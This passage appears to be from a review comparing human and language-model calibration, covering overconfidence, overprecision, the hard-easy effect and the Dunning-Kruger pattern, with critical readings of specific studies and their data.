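GPT-4o's confidence averaged 94%, with a standard deviation of under 6 points, so it used only the top of the scale. It may give "90%" when it has serious doubts, so that a small drop in confidence corresponds to a large drop in accuracy. If so, the steep line shows poor calibration but is not evidence of poor resolution. In the fitted lines, confidence accounted for 9% of the variation in whether GPT-4o was right, 8% for o1 and 11% for Llama 3.1, but only 5% for people. Pooling hundreds of people who use the scale differently probably lowers the human figure. Still, these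 three models' confidence seems to have been at least as informative as people's, and relabelling their confidence levels could remove much of the error.

Steyvers and Peters cite a 2024 study by Cash and colleagues in which people and models did the same task. Both tended to be overconfident, and their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones about equally well. Both this study and the one by Sun and colleagues found overconfidence, but the large gap that Sun and colleagues found between people and models may be specific to their questions or models.

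People and models were also unsure about different questions. The correlation between their confidence was only 0.08, so they probably weren't responding to the same signs of difficulty.

In a second experiment, people answered the same kind of question and could then revise their answers. Seeing a model's answer raised their accuracy by 5.6 percentage points more than a second look alone, but also raised their overconfidence by 4.2 points. When they also saw the model's stated confidence, their overconfidence rose by 7.6 points, but their accuracy rose by 7.1, which was not significantly more than with the answer alone.

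### Ranges that are too narrow

Researchers usually test for overprecision by asking for ranges and measuring how many contain the true value. When people gave ranges they were 90% sure of, fewer than half contained the true value.

In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) tested small commercial models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of something nobody has counted. The models gave ranges for 500 test questions from Science Olympiad material, with answers expressed as powers of ten. Their 99% confidence ranges contained the correct answer about 65% of the time.

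Asking GPT-4o-mini for more certainty made almost no difference to its coverage, which was 63% when the target was 90%, 59% when it was 95%, and 64% when it was 99%.

At least one answer in the key is wrong. One of the sample questions that Epstein and colleagues print is how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, and the key gives 10¹³. A penny covers about 2.85 square centimetres and the state about 116,000 square kilometres, so it would take about 4 × 10¹⁴ pennies. A model that gave a range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ would have been right but marked wrong. One wrong answer among a few samples isn't enough to estimate the key's error rate, but a test of 99% ranges needs a nearly perfect key. The flat coverage is better evidence of overprecision than the 65% figure, because wider ranges should have contained more of the key's answers, including some of the wrong ones.

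Epstein and colleagues propose that a "perception tunnel" causes the flat coverage. Under this theory, each time a model answers a question, it considers only a random part of the plausible possibilities and treats that part as the whole. If the part holds 65% of the total probability, a 90% range taken from it covers 0.9 × 65%, or about 59%, and a 99% range covers about 64%. Coverage cannot exceed 65%, whatever percentage the prompt specifies. This fits GPT-4o-mini's results fairly well, but so would the simpler theory that the model largely ignored the percentage in the prompt.

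GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities reflected more uncertainty than its stated ranges. Epstein and colleagues built ranges from these probabilities by adding powers of ten, most probable first, until their total probability reached the requested percentage. These ranges contained the true answer 85%, 89% and 90% of the time. The researchers also got the stated ranges close to the requested coverage by measuring how far true answers fell outside them on other questions and widening every range accordingly.

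Newer models do better. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) gave 11 models 1,000 forecasting questions with numerical answers, such as the size of the silver supply deficit in 2025. The questions came from news articles and resolved between September 2025 and January 2026. The models could search about 320,000 articles from earlier in 2025 before giving a 90% range.

| Model | Coverage of 90% ranges |
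|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

Even the best model's ranges missed the correct answer about twice as often as they should have. Unlike GPT-4o-mini, though, these models adjusted their ranges to the confidence level in the prompt. Three models that Qin and Andriushchenko tested at 80%, 90% and 95% gave wider ranges at the higher levels, but not wide enough, and the shortfall grew as the level rose. When the prompt named no level, the share of GPT-5.4's ranges that contained the correct answer dropped to 68%. All the models also tended to give wider ranges when their central estimates were further off, so the width of a range gave some indication of how hard the question was for the model.

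Coverage fell as questions got harder. Averaged over the models, it was about 86% when they searched for articles once and 65% when they searched five times, presumably because they searched more on questions they found difficult. Coverage also fell as answers got larger, from above 80% for most models when the answer was between 1 and 10 to below 65% for most when it was above 100,000. Even 86% is below the target, which resembles the human pattern in which overprecision shrinks on easier questions but doesn't reverse.

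The human figure comes from people who answered different questions without a search tool, and neither study of models included human participants. The results therefore don't show that models now give better ranges than people.

Wide ranges can also have low coverage. In *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026), models predicted ranges for how well algorithms would perform. GPT-5's ranges contained the true value 15% of the time and Gemini 3's 13%, worse than the 36.5% for random ranges. The models' ranges were in the wrong places, even though they were 8 to 27 times wider than the algorithms' actual confidence intervals. This is still overprecision, because a forecaster whose central guess is far off needs a range wide enough to allow for the error. But telling such a model to be less precise might not help much.

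### Questions chosen because they mislead

All of these results depend on which questions the researchers asked, and psychologists have argued for decades about whether human overconfidence partly results from the choice of questions.

*Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) proposed a theory that explains both overconfidence and the hard-easy effect without assuming that people misjudge themselves. When people don't know an answer, they rely on a clue that usually works, and their confidence reflects how often it works in ordinary life. Suppose someone guesses that a country's capital is its best-known city, and this is right for 80% of countries. If she is 80% confident in each guess, she is perfectly calibrated over all countries. But if a quiz writer chooses Australia, Turkey, Brazil and Kazakhstan because they make interesting questions, instead of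 choosing countries at random, she gets all four wrong at 80% confidence.

The quiz then shows 80 points of overconfidence in someone whose judgment is fine. The psychologist Peter Juslin made a similar argument in 1994. The remedy is to draw questions at random from the situations people actually face. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) describes this as part of a broader method called representative design.

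Gigerenzer's second objection, in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991), is that researchers have ignored the difference between the probability of a single case and a frequency. Someone who says she is 80% sure of one answer may not mean that eight in ten such answers are right, and asking her how many she got right may give a different result.

The selection objection also applies to models, and especially clearly to some tests of them. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) included a test in which models judged answers supplied by the researchers, about half of them deliberately false. The models were overconfident. But a model that tends to rate answers as true could be well suited to ordinary use, where most answers may be true, and still look overconfident on any test in which half are false.

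The most extreme case is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in 2025. Its makers tested candidate questions on leading models and kept the ones the models got wrong. If a perfectly calibrated model had 80% confidence in its answer to each of 1,000 candidate questions, it would get about 800 right. On an exam made up of the 200 it missed, its accuracy would be zero and its overconfidence 80 points, entirely because of how the questions were selected. A high calibration error on this exam is therefore very weak evidence of overconfidence in the models used for screening.

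For later models the effect is smaller but harder to estimate. Suppose a new model is also calibrated and also puts 80% on those 200 questions. If its errors are unrelated to the old model's, it gets 160 right and shows no overconfidence. If it shares enough of the old errors to get only 100 right, it appears overconfident by 30 points. Calibration error could therefore fall from one generation to the next because the new models make different mistakes, even if they are no better at judging their own accuracy. To tell whether a drop came from different mistakes or better self-assessment, a researcher would also need the models' confidence on the rejected questions.

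Selection can't explain everything, however. In the comparison by Sun and colleagues, a program derived the questions by fixed rules, so nobody picked them for being tricky. They still aren't a random sample of what people ask chatbots, and a clue that works on ordinary text might fail on them. But people answered the same questions and were only slightly overconfident. For selection to explain the gap, the questions would have to mislead models but not people. That may be true of GPT-3.5, which got 35% right, but it is less plausible for o1, which got 81% right.

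*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* provides stronger evidence. Models' confidence in the four options of a multiple-choice question added up to far more than 100%. The choice of questions can't explain this excess, because exactly one option is right however tricky the question is. But the models were in the unusual position of rating options they may not have chosen themselves, so the result doesn't show how large the error is for answers they give of their own accord.

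Michael and colleagues largely removed this source of error by asking for a probability for each option and rescaling the numbers when they didn't add up to 100%. Their 11 models, which included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, still averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. On logic problems from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, the models got 58.6% right and tended to be overconfident. On science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them, all but the smallest model were underconfident. The average gap of 9 points therefore depends partly on the mix of tests, and including more science trivia would have reduced or eliminated the measured overconfidence.

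The objection also applies to numerical ranges. Journalists tend to report surprising numbers, and Qin and Andriushchenko built their questions from news articles and removed any that a model could answer by simple recall or calculation. A forecaster whose ranges are sensible for ordinary quantities might miss more than 10% of such numbers. This seems unlikely to explain the whole shortfall, because some models missed nearly twice as often as others on the same questions, but it could explain part of the best models' error.

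### Current models

There is good evidence that, for models up to about mid-2025, stated confidence is too high on difficult questions. It comes from several research groups and kinds of question, including some that nobody selected for trickiness, such as the life-expectancy questions that Michael and colleagues built from official mortality tables. The size of the error is much less certain. It depends heavily on the model and on how the question is asked, and it ranged from 15 to 60 points across five models on one set of questions.

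The best evidence on models from 2026 is about overprecision, which means giving ranges that are too narrow. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did this, although Qin and Andriushchenko found that newer generations from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally did better than older ones. There is less evidence on single answers, and it is more mixed. DeepSeek Flash was close to calibrated or clearly underconfident on trivia, depending on when Meyer and colleagues asked. But those questions were easy for it, so it could still be overconfident on hard ones.

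Measuring overestimation in the strict sense requires a model to estimate its total score, and neither Sun and colleagues nor Michael and colleagues base their overconfidence figures on such estimates. Overplacement has received even less attention. None of these experiments asked a model whether it had done better than other models, or than the people who answered the same questions. It is an open question whether a model would, like people, rank itself too low on hard tasks. This would be easy to test, since the 2,000 questions that Sun and colleagues used already come with human scores.

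## The hard-easy effect

The hard-easy effect is greater overconfidence on hard questions than on easy ones. A model that is 20 points overconfident on both is overconfident but doesn't show the effect. Measuring the effect requires questions at several levels of difficulty. If a researcher plots overconfidence against difficulty, the slope of the line is the size of the effect, regardless of the line's height. Someone who is underconfident by 5 points on hard questions and by 20 points on easy ones therefore shows the effect without ever being overconfident.

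Psychologists usually trace the effect to Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, who reported it in 1977. Moore and Healy later ran an experiment that shows its size. At Carnegie Mellon University, 82 participants each took 18 ten-question trivia quizzes, with an easy, a medium and a hard quiz on each of six topics. After answering, but before seeing their marks, they divided 100% among the 11 possible scores. The estimated score is the average of those scores, weighted by the percentages. Participants could earn up to $2 for accurate estimates, under a rule that made honest estimates the most profitable.

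| Quiz | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 |

Actual scores fell by 8.15 points from the easy quizzes to the hard ones, while people's estimates fell by 7.14. The estimates therefore fell 0.88 points for every point that actual scores fell. We call this ratio *responsiveness*.

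### Why incomplete tracking produces the effect

Suppose someone's accuracy and confidence both average 70%, so that she has no overconfidence overall. When the questions change, her confidence moves in the right direction, but only by 0.4 points for every point of accuracy:

confidence = 70 + 0.4 × (accuracy − 70)

| Questions | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 80% | −15 points |
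| Medium | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Hard | 45% | 60% | +15 points |

Writing *m* for the shared mean and *b* for responsiveness gives the general rule:

overconfidence = *m* + *b* × (accuracy − *m*) − accuracy = (1 − *b*) × (*m* − accuracy)

If difficulty is the percentage of wrong answers, each extra point of difficulty adds 1 − *b* points of overconfidence. This slope is 0.6 in the example and 0.12 in Moore and Healy's experiment. It is 0 for someone whose confidence rises one point for each point of accuracy, and 1 for someone who gives every question the same confidence. Adding 10 points to every confidence judgment in the table would raise overconfidence to −5, +10 and +25 but leave the slope at 0.6.

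The core of the statistical explanation is that any answerer whose confidence rises with its accuracy, but by a smaller amount (a responsiveness between 0 and 1), must show the hard-easy effect. Similarly, a thermometer that moves only four degrees for every ten-degree change in temperature will read too warm in winter and too cold in summer, without any bias specific to either season. Finding the effect in both people and language models is therefore very weak evidence that they judge confidence in the same way, and the size of their responsiveness is more informative.

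The arithmetic doesn't explain why responsiveness should be below 1, but Moore and Healy's model of confidence offers a reason. It treats a person's gut feeling after a quiz as her true score plus a random error. By Bayes' rule, her best estimate is a weighted average of that feeling and the score she expected beforehand:

estimate = *w* × expected score + (1 − *w*) × gut feeling

where *w* = variance of the error / (variance of the error + variance of true scores)

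(The weight that Moore and Healy print has an extra term for individual skill and luck in the numerator. That seems to be a slip, since it would make people discount even an error-free gut feeling, which the paper says they shouldn't do. It doesn't affect the direction of the prediction.)

Suppose she expects 5 out of 10, true scores have a variance of 4, and the error in her gut feeling has a variance of 6. Then *w* is 0.6 and her responsiveness is 0.4. When she scores 9, her gut feeling averages 9 but her estimate averages 6.6. When she scores 1, her estimate averages 3.4.

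She isn't making a mistake. If the model is right, her true scores average 6.6 across all the quizzes for which she estimates 6.6. She looks biased only to someone who already knows the true scores and sorts the quizzes by them. Moore and Healy don't claim that people follow Bayes' rule exactly, and their prediction requires only that people's estimates fall between what they expected and what happened.

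### How much of the human effect survives

Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu had already argued in 1994 that error in people's judgments pulls their estimates towards the middle. Error alone isn't quite enough to do this. If the quiz taker reported her gut feeling without discounting it, her reports after scoring 9 would still average 9, as long as the scale had room for errors in both directions. But after a perfect 10 she can err only downwards, and after a zero only upwards. Limits like these can produce a hard-easy effect even without discounting. Moore and Healy point out that their model also covers estimates with no floor or ceiling.

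In 2000, Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Henrik Olsson published a broader critique that included the effect of the ends of the confidence scale. On a two-option question, confidence runs from 50% to 100%. If the questions are so hard that everyone is guessing, accuracy is 50%, and any confidence above the minimum counts as overconfidence.

Their other objection is that luck can produce the effect. A lucky guess raises accuracy and so lowers overconfidence by the same amount. Someone who has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, and always states 70% confidence, might get 16 out of 20 on one quiz and 12 on another. A researcher who uses those scores to label the first quiz easy and the second hard will find her 10 points underconfident on the easy quiz and 10 points overconfident on the hard one, even though the quizzes were equally difficult and she was perfectly calibrated.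 When Juslin and his colleagues reviewed studies with two-option general-knowledge questions and corrected for both problems, little of the effect remained.

The objection about luck mostly doesn't apply to Moore and Healy's experiment, because they assigned the difficulty levels in advance, but the objection about the scale does. The average score on the hard quizzes was 0.71, so at least 29% of those scores must have been zero, and people who scored zero couldn't underestimate their scores. Some of the 0.79 points of overestimation probably comes from this floor. Between the easy and medium quizzes, responsiveness was 0.92, so the slope was only 0.08.

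The effect also appears when people judge their chances before doing a task. In *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians*, Lévy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel (2017) had 410 people in Paris and Montreal solve anagrams at up to three levels of difficulty. The participants estimated their chance of passing each level before they started, after four rounds, and again if they passed the first level and chose to go on. They were underconfident about the easy first level, which 87% of them passed, and overconfident about the harder ones.

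Lévy-Garboua and colleagues argue that a model of rational learning can't explain a bias that exists before the task. They propose that people who are unsure of a belief imagine an objection to it and give the objection too much weight. Someone who expects to pass imagines failing and lowers her estimate, while someone who expects to fail imagines passing and raises hers. But the participants had watched a one-minute demonstration, which gave them a rough impression of the difficulty. Discounting that impression would also pull their estimates towards the middle, so the experiment doesn't clearly require a new mechanism to explain the result.

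The hard-easy effect that remains in humans is probably real but modest, at least when people estimate their scores on a quiz they have just taken. A slope of 0.6 or 0.9 in a language model would be a larger effect.

### Eleven models and six question sets

Michael and colleagues measured overconfidence across tasks of varying difficulty and published their analysis plan in advance. Overall, confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. The table breaks this result down by question set, averaged over the 11 models.

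| Question set | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ: science trivia | 96% | 91% | −5 points |
| SAT: reading comprehension | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| BoolQ: true/false trivia | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| LSAT: logic problems | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| LifeEval: age at death | 53% | 61% | +7 |
| HaluEval: judging supplied answers | 52% | 69% | +17 |

It isn't clear how Michael and colleagues weighted the sets. Weighting them by number of questions gives 81% confidence and 72% accuracy. Both are lower than the published averages, but the gap is still 9 points.

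From SciQ to the LSAT, accuracy fell by 38 points and confidence by only 7, a responsiveness of about 0.2. But the sets differ in more than difficulty. The models were less accurate on BoolQ than on the SAT questions but 10 points more confident, perhaps because a true/false question leaves only one alternative to consider. Accuracy on HaluEval doesn't measure difficulty, because the researchers decided in advance which of the supplied answers would be false.

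The LSAT average also combines two very different groups of models. Four got between 95% and 97% of the problems right, and the other seven got between 29% and 45%. The difficulty of a question set therefore depends on the model. The test was easy for o3, which was 15 points underconfident, while GPT-4o was 50 points overconfident on the same problems.

### LifeEval

Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping everything else about the question the same. One question is about an American man who has lived to at least 25. The model has to guess his age at death and state how likely its guess is to be within 5 years of the truth. Other questions change the man's age, make him a woman, or set the margin at 1, 10 or 20 years. LifeEval has 808 questions.

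Suppose the model guesses that a 25-year-old man will die at 78, with a margin of 1 year. The guess is right if he dies at 77, 78 or 79. Using official US mortality tables, the researchers multiply the chance that a 25-year-old man reaches each of these ages by the chance that he then dies before his next birthday. To take round numbers, if 60% of such men reach 77 and 5% of the survivors die at each age, the three chances are 3.0%, 2.9% and 2.7%. The guess has about a 9% chance of being right, and the researchers compare this directly with the model's stated confidence.

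This method avoids the problem of luck because it scores a guess by its probability of success, not by the outcome for one particular man. A question's difficulty is the chance that the best possible guess would fail, so it doesn't depend on the model's answers. On average, the best possible guesses would have succeeded 56.8% of the time. All the models except the smallest scored between 53% and 55%, so their guesses were nearly as good as possible, and most of their error was in their confidence.

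With a margin of 1 year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but their guesses had a 9.6% chance of being right. With a margin of 20 years, their confidence was 80.5% and the actual chance was 92.0%. The models therefore went from 24.6 points overconfident to 11.5 points underconfident. Their confidence rose by 46 points while the actual chance rose by 82, so their responsiveness, the ratio of the two changes, was 0.56.

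The table gives each model's slope, which is how many points overconfidence rises for each extra point of difficulty. The last column matters because the mortality tables are public and models may have learned them in training. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 read every answer and judge whether it clearly used specific values from the mortality tables.

| Model | Type | Slope | Answers that clearly used the tables |
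|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 0.05 | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | reasoning | 0.09 | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | reasoning | 0.18 | 0% |
| o3 | reasoning | 0.19 | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | chat | 0.19 | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | reasoning | 0.33 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | chat | 0.60 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | chat | 0.78 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | chat | 0.87 | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | chat | 0.94 | 10% |
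| Claude Haiku 3 | chat | 1.00 | 0% |

The average slope was 0.17 for models sold as reasoning models, which typically work through a problem at length before answering, and 0.73 for the chat models. By the rule derived above, these slopes correspond to a responsiveness of about 0.83 and 0.27. The conversion is approximate because LifeEval defines difficulty by the best possible guess, not the model's own. Claude Haiku 3 had a responsiveness of roughly zero. Its confidence averaged 80% and hardly depended on how likely its guess was to be right.

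The averages may understate the gap between the two types. Gemini 2.5 Flash counts as a chat model here, but its slope was similar to o3's, and it was one of the four models that got nearly all the LSAT problems right. Without it, the chat models' average slope would be 0.84.

The reasoning models' mean confidence (53.5%) was close to their mean accuracy (54.2%), so they weren't overconfident on average. They still showed a small hard-easy effect, but their overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones cancelled out in the average.

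Knowledge of the mortality tables is probably part of the reason the lowest slopes are so low. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro used table values in most of their answers. When Michael and colleagues kept only the answers with no sign of the tables, o3's slope rose from 0.19 to 0.41, though only 36 answers were left. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is the best evidence that a model can have a low slope without the tables, because its slope was still 0.18 on the 692 answers that showed no sign of them. The chat models' average slope also hardly changed under this restriction.

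Moore and Healy's explanation for low responsiveness doesn't fit the chat models well. They propose that a person discounts her gut feeling because it is unreliable. But the LifeEval question includes the margin of error, so the difference between 1 year and 20 is not unreliable information. The rule above explains why Haiku's flat confidence produces a steep hard-easy effect, but not why its confidence is flat. Haiku may just have a habit of giving the same few numbers.

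### Difficulty the model can't read in the question

The same feature of LifeEval raises an objection to it as a test of self-assessment. A student taking a trivia quiz has to judge how hard each question is for her from what comes to mind. In LifeEval, much of the difficulty is stated in the question, and the rest can be calculated from mortality statistics. A model with good statistics could therefore do well even if it couldn't tell what it knows from what it doesn't.

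The results on the other question sets support this objection. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no hard-easy effect on LifeEval, but it was 99% confident on BoolQ, where it got 85% right, and 93% confident on the SAT questions, where it got 99% right. DeepSeek-R1 was also more confident on BoolQ than on the SAT questions, although its accuracy was about 10 points lower on BoolQ. The two models' near-perfect responsiveness on LifeEval evidently didn't carry over to questions whose difficulty they had to judge for themselves.

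Failing LifeEval is still informative, even though passing it isn't good evidence of self-assessment. A model that barely responds to difficulty stated in the question is unlikely to do better when the difficulty isn't stated.

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 (70B) multiple-choice questions whose difficulty wasn't stated. The questions covered physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level, and people with doctorates or working towards them wrote the expert questions. All three models did about as well on college biology as on high-school biology, so their actual accuracy is a better guide to how hard the questions were for them than the education level.

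Xu and colleagues compared several ways of asking for confidence. In the most common one, the model answers a question and then states its confidence in the answer. In a version closer to Moore and Healy's experiment, the model answers ten questions and estimates how many it got right.

The researchers' own method, *answer-free confidence estimation*, uses two separate requests. In the first, they give the model ten questions and ask only for the answers. In the second, they ask it to estimate, without answering them, how many of the same questions it can answer correctly, from 0 to 10. They then compare this estimate with the model's score on the first request.

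The table gives the expected calibration error, in percentage points, on one of the easiest sets of questions and one of the hardest.

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet | Llama 3 (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High-school biology** (88–95% right) | | | |
| Confidence stated after each answer | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Answer-free estimate | 6.1 | 11.3 | 10.3 |
| **Expert chemistry** (31–38% right) | | | |
| Confidence stated after each answer | 48.5 | 51.8 | 50.7 |
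| Answer-free estimate | 16.1 | 21.7 | 22.2 |

The answer-free method greatly reduced the error on hard questions but increased it on easy ones, where Xu and colleagues acknowledge it can make models underconfident. Part of the gain on hard questions therefore came from lower confidence in general. The researchers also found that GPT-4o's confidence followed its accuracy more closely.

The calibration errors allow a rough estimate of how much more closely GPT-4o's confidence tracked its accuracy when it hadn't just answered the question. If it was overconfident at every confidence level on expert chemistry, its confidence there averaged about 84% when it had just answered and 54% when it hadn't. On high-school biology, its confidence must have been within a few points of its 95% accuracy in both cases. Its responsiveness, the change in confidence per point of change in accuracy, was therefore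 about 0.2 when it had just answered and 0.7 when it hadn't. Responsiveness was about 0.45 when GPT-4o answered ten questions and then estimated its score, and 0.88 for people in Moore and Healy's experiment.

Xu and colleagues report that their method cut GPT-4o's average calibration error by 58%, which overstates the improvement. The averages printed for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet seem to be swapped, because each matches the other model's individual results. With the averages swapped back, GPT-4o's error fell from 23.2 to 13.2 points, or by 43%.

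The same contrast was starker in a smaller test, in which GPT-4o answered 100 open-ended questions from NaturalQuestions and 100 from SimpleQA, which is much harder.

| Method | NaturalQuestions: accuracy / confidence | SimpleQA: accuracy / confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated after each answer | 74% / 77% | 31% / 87% |
| Estimated score after ten answers | 74% / 78% | 36% / 78% |
| Answer-free estimate | 74% / 75% | 36% / 25% |

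When GPT-4o stated its confidence after each answer, it was more confident on hard questions than on easier ones. When it estimated its score after ten answers, its estimates were the same for both. Only the estimates it made without answering the questions fell on the hard ones, and they fell by more than its accuracy did, which is the reverse of the hard-easy effect.

One figure in the last row must be wrong. Xu and colleagues report a calibration error of 6 points for it, but calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which is 11 points. Even if the true average confidence was 42%, the highest value consistent with a 6-point error, responsiveness would still be close to 0.9. However, each average is based on only about ten estimates, because each request contained ten questions.

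GPT-4o gave much better estimates for the same questions when it didn't also have to answer them, so its low responsiveness after answering doesn't mean it had no information about difficulty. Xu and colleagues suggest that producing answers interferes with judging confidence, but they say the mechanism is unclear.

The comparison with people is less secure. Xu and colleagues couldn't get Moore and Healy's questions, so they compared the models' results on science exams with the human results on trivia. People got 7% right on the hardest quizzes, whereas a model guessing on four-option questions would average 25%. People also estimated their scores after taking the quiz, but the answer-free method asks for a model's confidence without having it answer the questions. This method brought GPT-4o closer to the human results even though it was less like the human experiment.

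### GPT-4 and people on the same questions

Yoshizawa, Onzo and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements*, avoided this problem by giving people and a model the same questions. Eighty-seven Japanese speakers answered 60 general-knowledge questions about Japan and rated their confidence from 0 to 100% after each answer. Twenty questions were open-ended, 20 offered two options and 20 offered four. An open-ended question might be "What is the largest lake in Japan?" The researchers then gave GPT-4 the same questions 87 times.

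| Format | People: accuracy / confidence | GPT-4: accuracy / confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | 73% / 72% | 87% / 95% |
| Four options | 73% / 70% | 88% / 97% |
| Open-ended | 52% / 56% | 78% / 93% |

People and GPT-4 both showed the hard-easy effect when questions went from two-option to open-ended. People went from 1 point underconfident to 4 points overconfident, and GPT-4 went from 8 points overconfident to 15. But people's confidence responded more to the drop in accuracy. It fell by 16 points when their accuracy fell by 21 (a responsiveness of 0.76), while GPT-4's confidence fell by 2 points when its accuracy fell by 9 (0.22).

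GPT-4's accuracy varied so little between formats that its figure is imprecise. The individual questions varied much more in difficulty, so they provide a better test. Yoshizawa and colleagues averaged accuracy and confidence for each of the 60 questions and found a correlation between the two of 0.83 for people and 0.33 for GPT-4. For each extra point of accuracy, people's confidence rose by about half a point more than GPT-4's. GPT-4's confidence was above 75% even on questions it never answered correctly.

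The human averages come from 87 different participants, while the GPT-4 averages come from 87 runs of one model. When a question was hard for people, many participants didn't know the answer and could notice that they were guessing. When GPT-4's accuracy on a question was very low, the model was repeatedly wrong, and it may have had a firm false belief about the answer instead of a gap in its knowledge. People are also often confident in common misconceptions, but averaging over 87 people makes this harder to see. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates the difference in responsiveness, although it is hard to attribute the whole difference to this.

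These results also come from GPT-4, an old model from 2023. Reasoning models did far better on LifeEval than the chat models of 2024.

### Models released in 2026

All the slopes given here come from models released by mid-2025. Evidence on newer models covers only parts of the difficulty range. In Nazzal's study of medical diagnoses, GPT-5.5 was right every time but still underconfident, which is consistent with the effect on easy questions. In Qin and Andriushchenko's forecasting test, which included several models from 2026, the ranges that models gave missed the true value more often on harder questions. A good test of the effect in a current model would need its stated confidence in single answers, on questions that span several levels of difficulty but don't reveal how hard they are.

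Such a test would have to include questions that are hard for the model, and these are becoming more difficult to find. Suppose one model gets 45% on an exam and its successor gets 95%, and both follow the confidence rule in the worked example above. The first model will be 15 points overconfident and the second 15 points underconfident, although the second model's confidence is no more responsive to difficulty than the first's. If researchers keep using the same exams, better models could appear to have overcome their overconfidence only because the questions have become easy for them.

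## The Dunning-Kruger pattern

In the Dunning-Kruger pattern, weak performers overestimate themselves most. The pattern concerns differences between the people or models answering questions, whereas the hard-easy effect concerns differences between the questions. The psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning described the pattern in 1999 and proposed an explanation. Most of the dispute since then has been about their explanation, and the pattern could be real even if that explanation is wrong.

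### Four experiments at Cornell

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, gave Cornell undergraduates four tests. In the first, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were and were scored on how well their ratings agreed with those of professional comedians. The other tests had definite right answers: 20 logic questions from a guide to the law school admission test, 20 questions on English grammar, and 10 Wason problems. In a Wason problem, you see four cards and a rule, such as "a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other", and choose which cards you need to turn over to check the rule.

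After each test, the students estimated their percentile rank among their classmates. On the three tests with right answers, they also estimated how many questions they had got right. On average across the four experiments, students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile but placed their ability at the 62nd.

| Test | Quarter | Test percentile: actual / estimated | Number right: actual / estimated |
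|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (20 questions) | Bottom | 12 / 62 | 9.6 / 14.2 |
| | Top | 86 / 68 | 16.9 / 14.0 |
| Grammar (20 questions) | Bottom | 10 / 61 | 9.2 / 12.9 |
| | Top | 89 / 70 | 16.4 / 16.9 |
| Wason problems (10) | Bottom | 13 / 53 | 0.3 / 5.5 |
| | Top | 90 / 79 | 10 / just under 9 |

The best-known figures from the Dunning-Kruger study are percentiles, which grossly exaggerate the error, according to Scientific American. On the logic test, the bottom quarter of participants placed themselves 50 percentile points too high, but they overestimated their score by only 4.6 questions out of 20, or 23 percentage points. Moore and Healy call the first error overplacement and the second overestimation. Only overestimation resembles the overconfidence that researchers measure in language models.

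Weak performers think they are much better than they are, but they usually still rate themselves below strong performers. Yarkoni (2010) makes this point in *what the Dunning-Kruger effect is and isn’t*, correcting a popular version of the finding in which incompetent people think they are better than experts. The table shows the same pattern except in logic, where weak performers' estimate of their score was 0.2 questions higher than strong performers'.

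Kruger and Dunning's explanation is that people often need the same knowledge to do a task and to judge how well they did it. Someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar will break it without noticing. People usually pick the answer that seems best to them, so someone who can't see her mistakes will assume she did well.

Kruger and Dunning limit this explanation to skills that consist mostly of knowledge. A basketball coach may understand the game well and still know that he can't dunk. People also need to know enough to come up with a plausible answer before they overrate themselves, which is why few overrate their ability to translate Slovenian proverbs.

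Two of the experiments tested the explanation directly. In one, students from the bottom and top quarters came back a few weeks after the grammar test and graded five classmates' tests. The bottom quarter's grades had an average correlation of 0.37 with the true scores, compared with 0.66 for the top quarter's. The top quarter then raised their estimates of their own rank, apparently because they had assumed their classmates knew as much as they did. The bottom quarter didn't lower theirs, even though they had just seen better work than their own.

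In the other experiment, 140 students took the Wason test. Half then read a short guide to solving such problems, while the other half did an unrelated task. All of them then marked each of their own test answers right or wrong. In the bottom quarter, students who had read the guide marked 9.3 of their 10 answers accurately, compared with 3.5 for those who had not. They also lowered their estimated score from 5.3 to 1.0, while the untrained students raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

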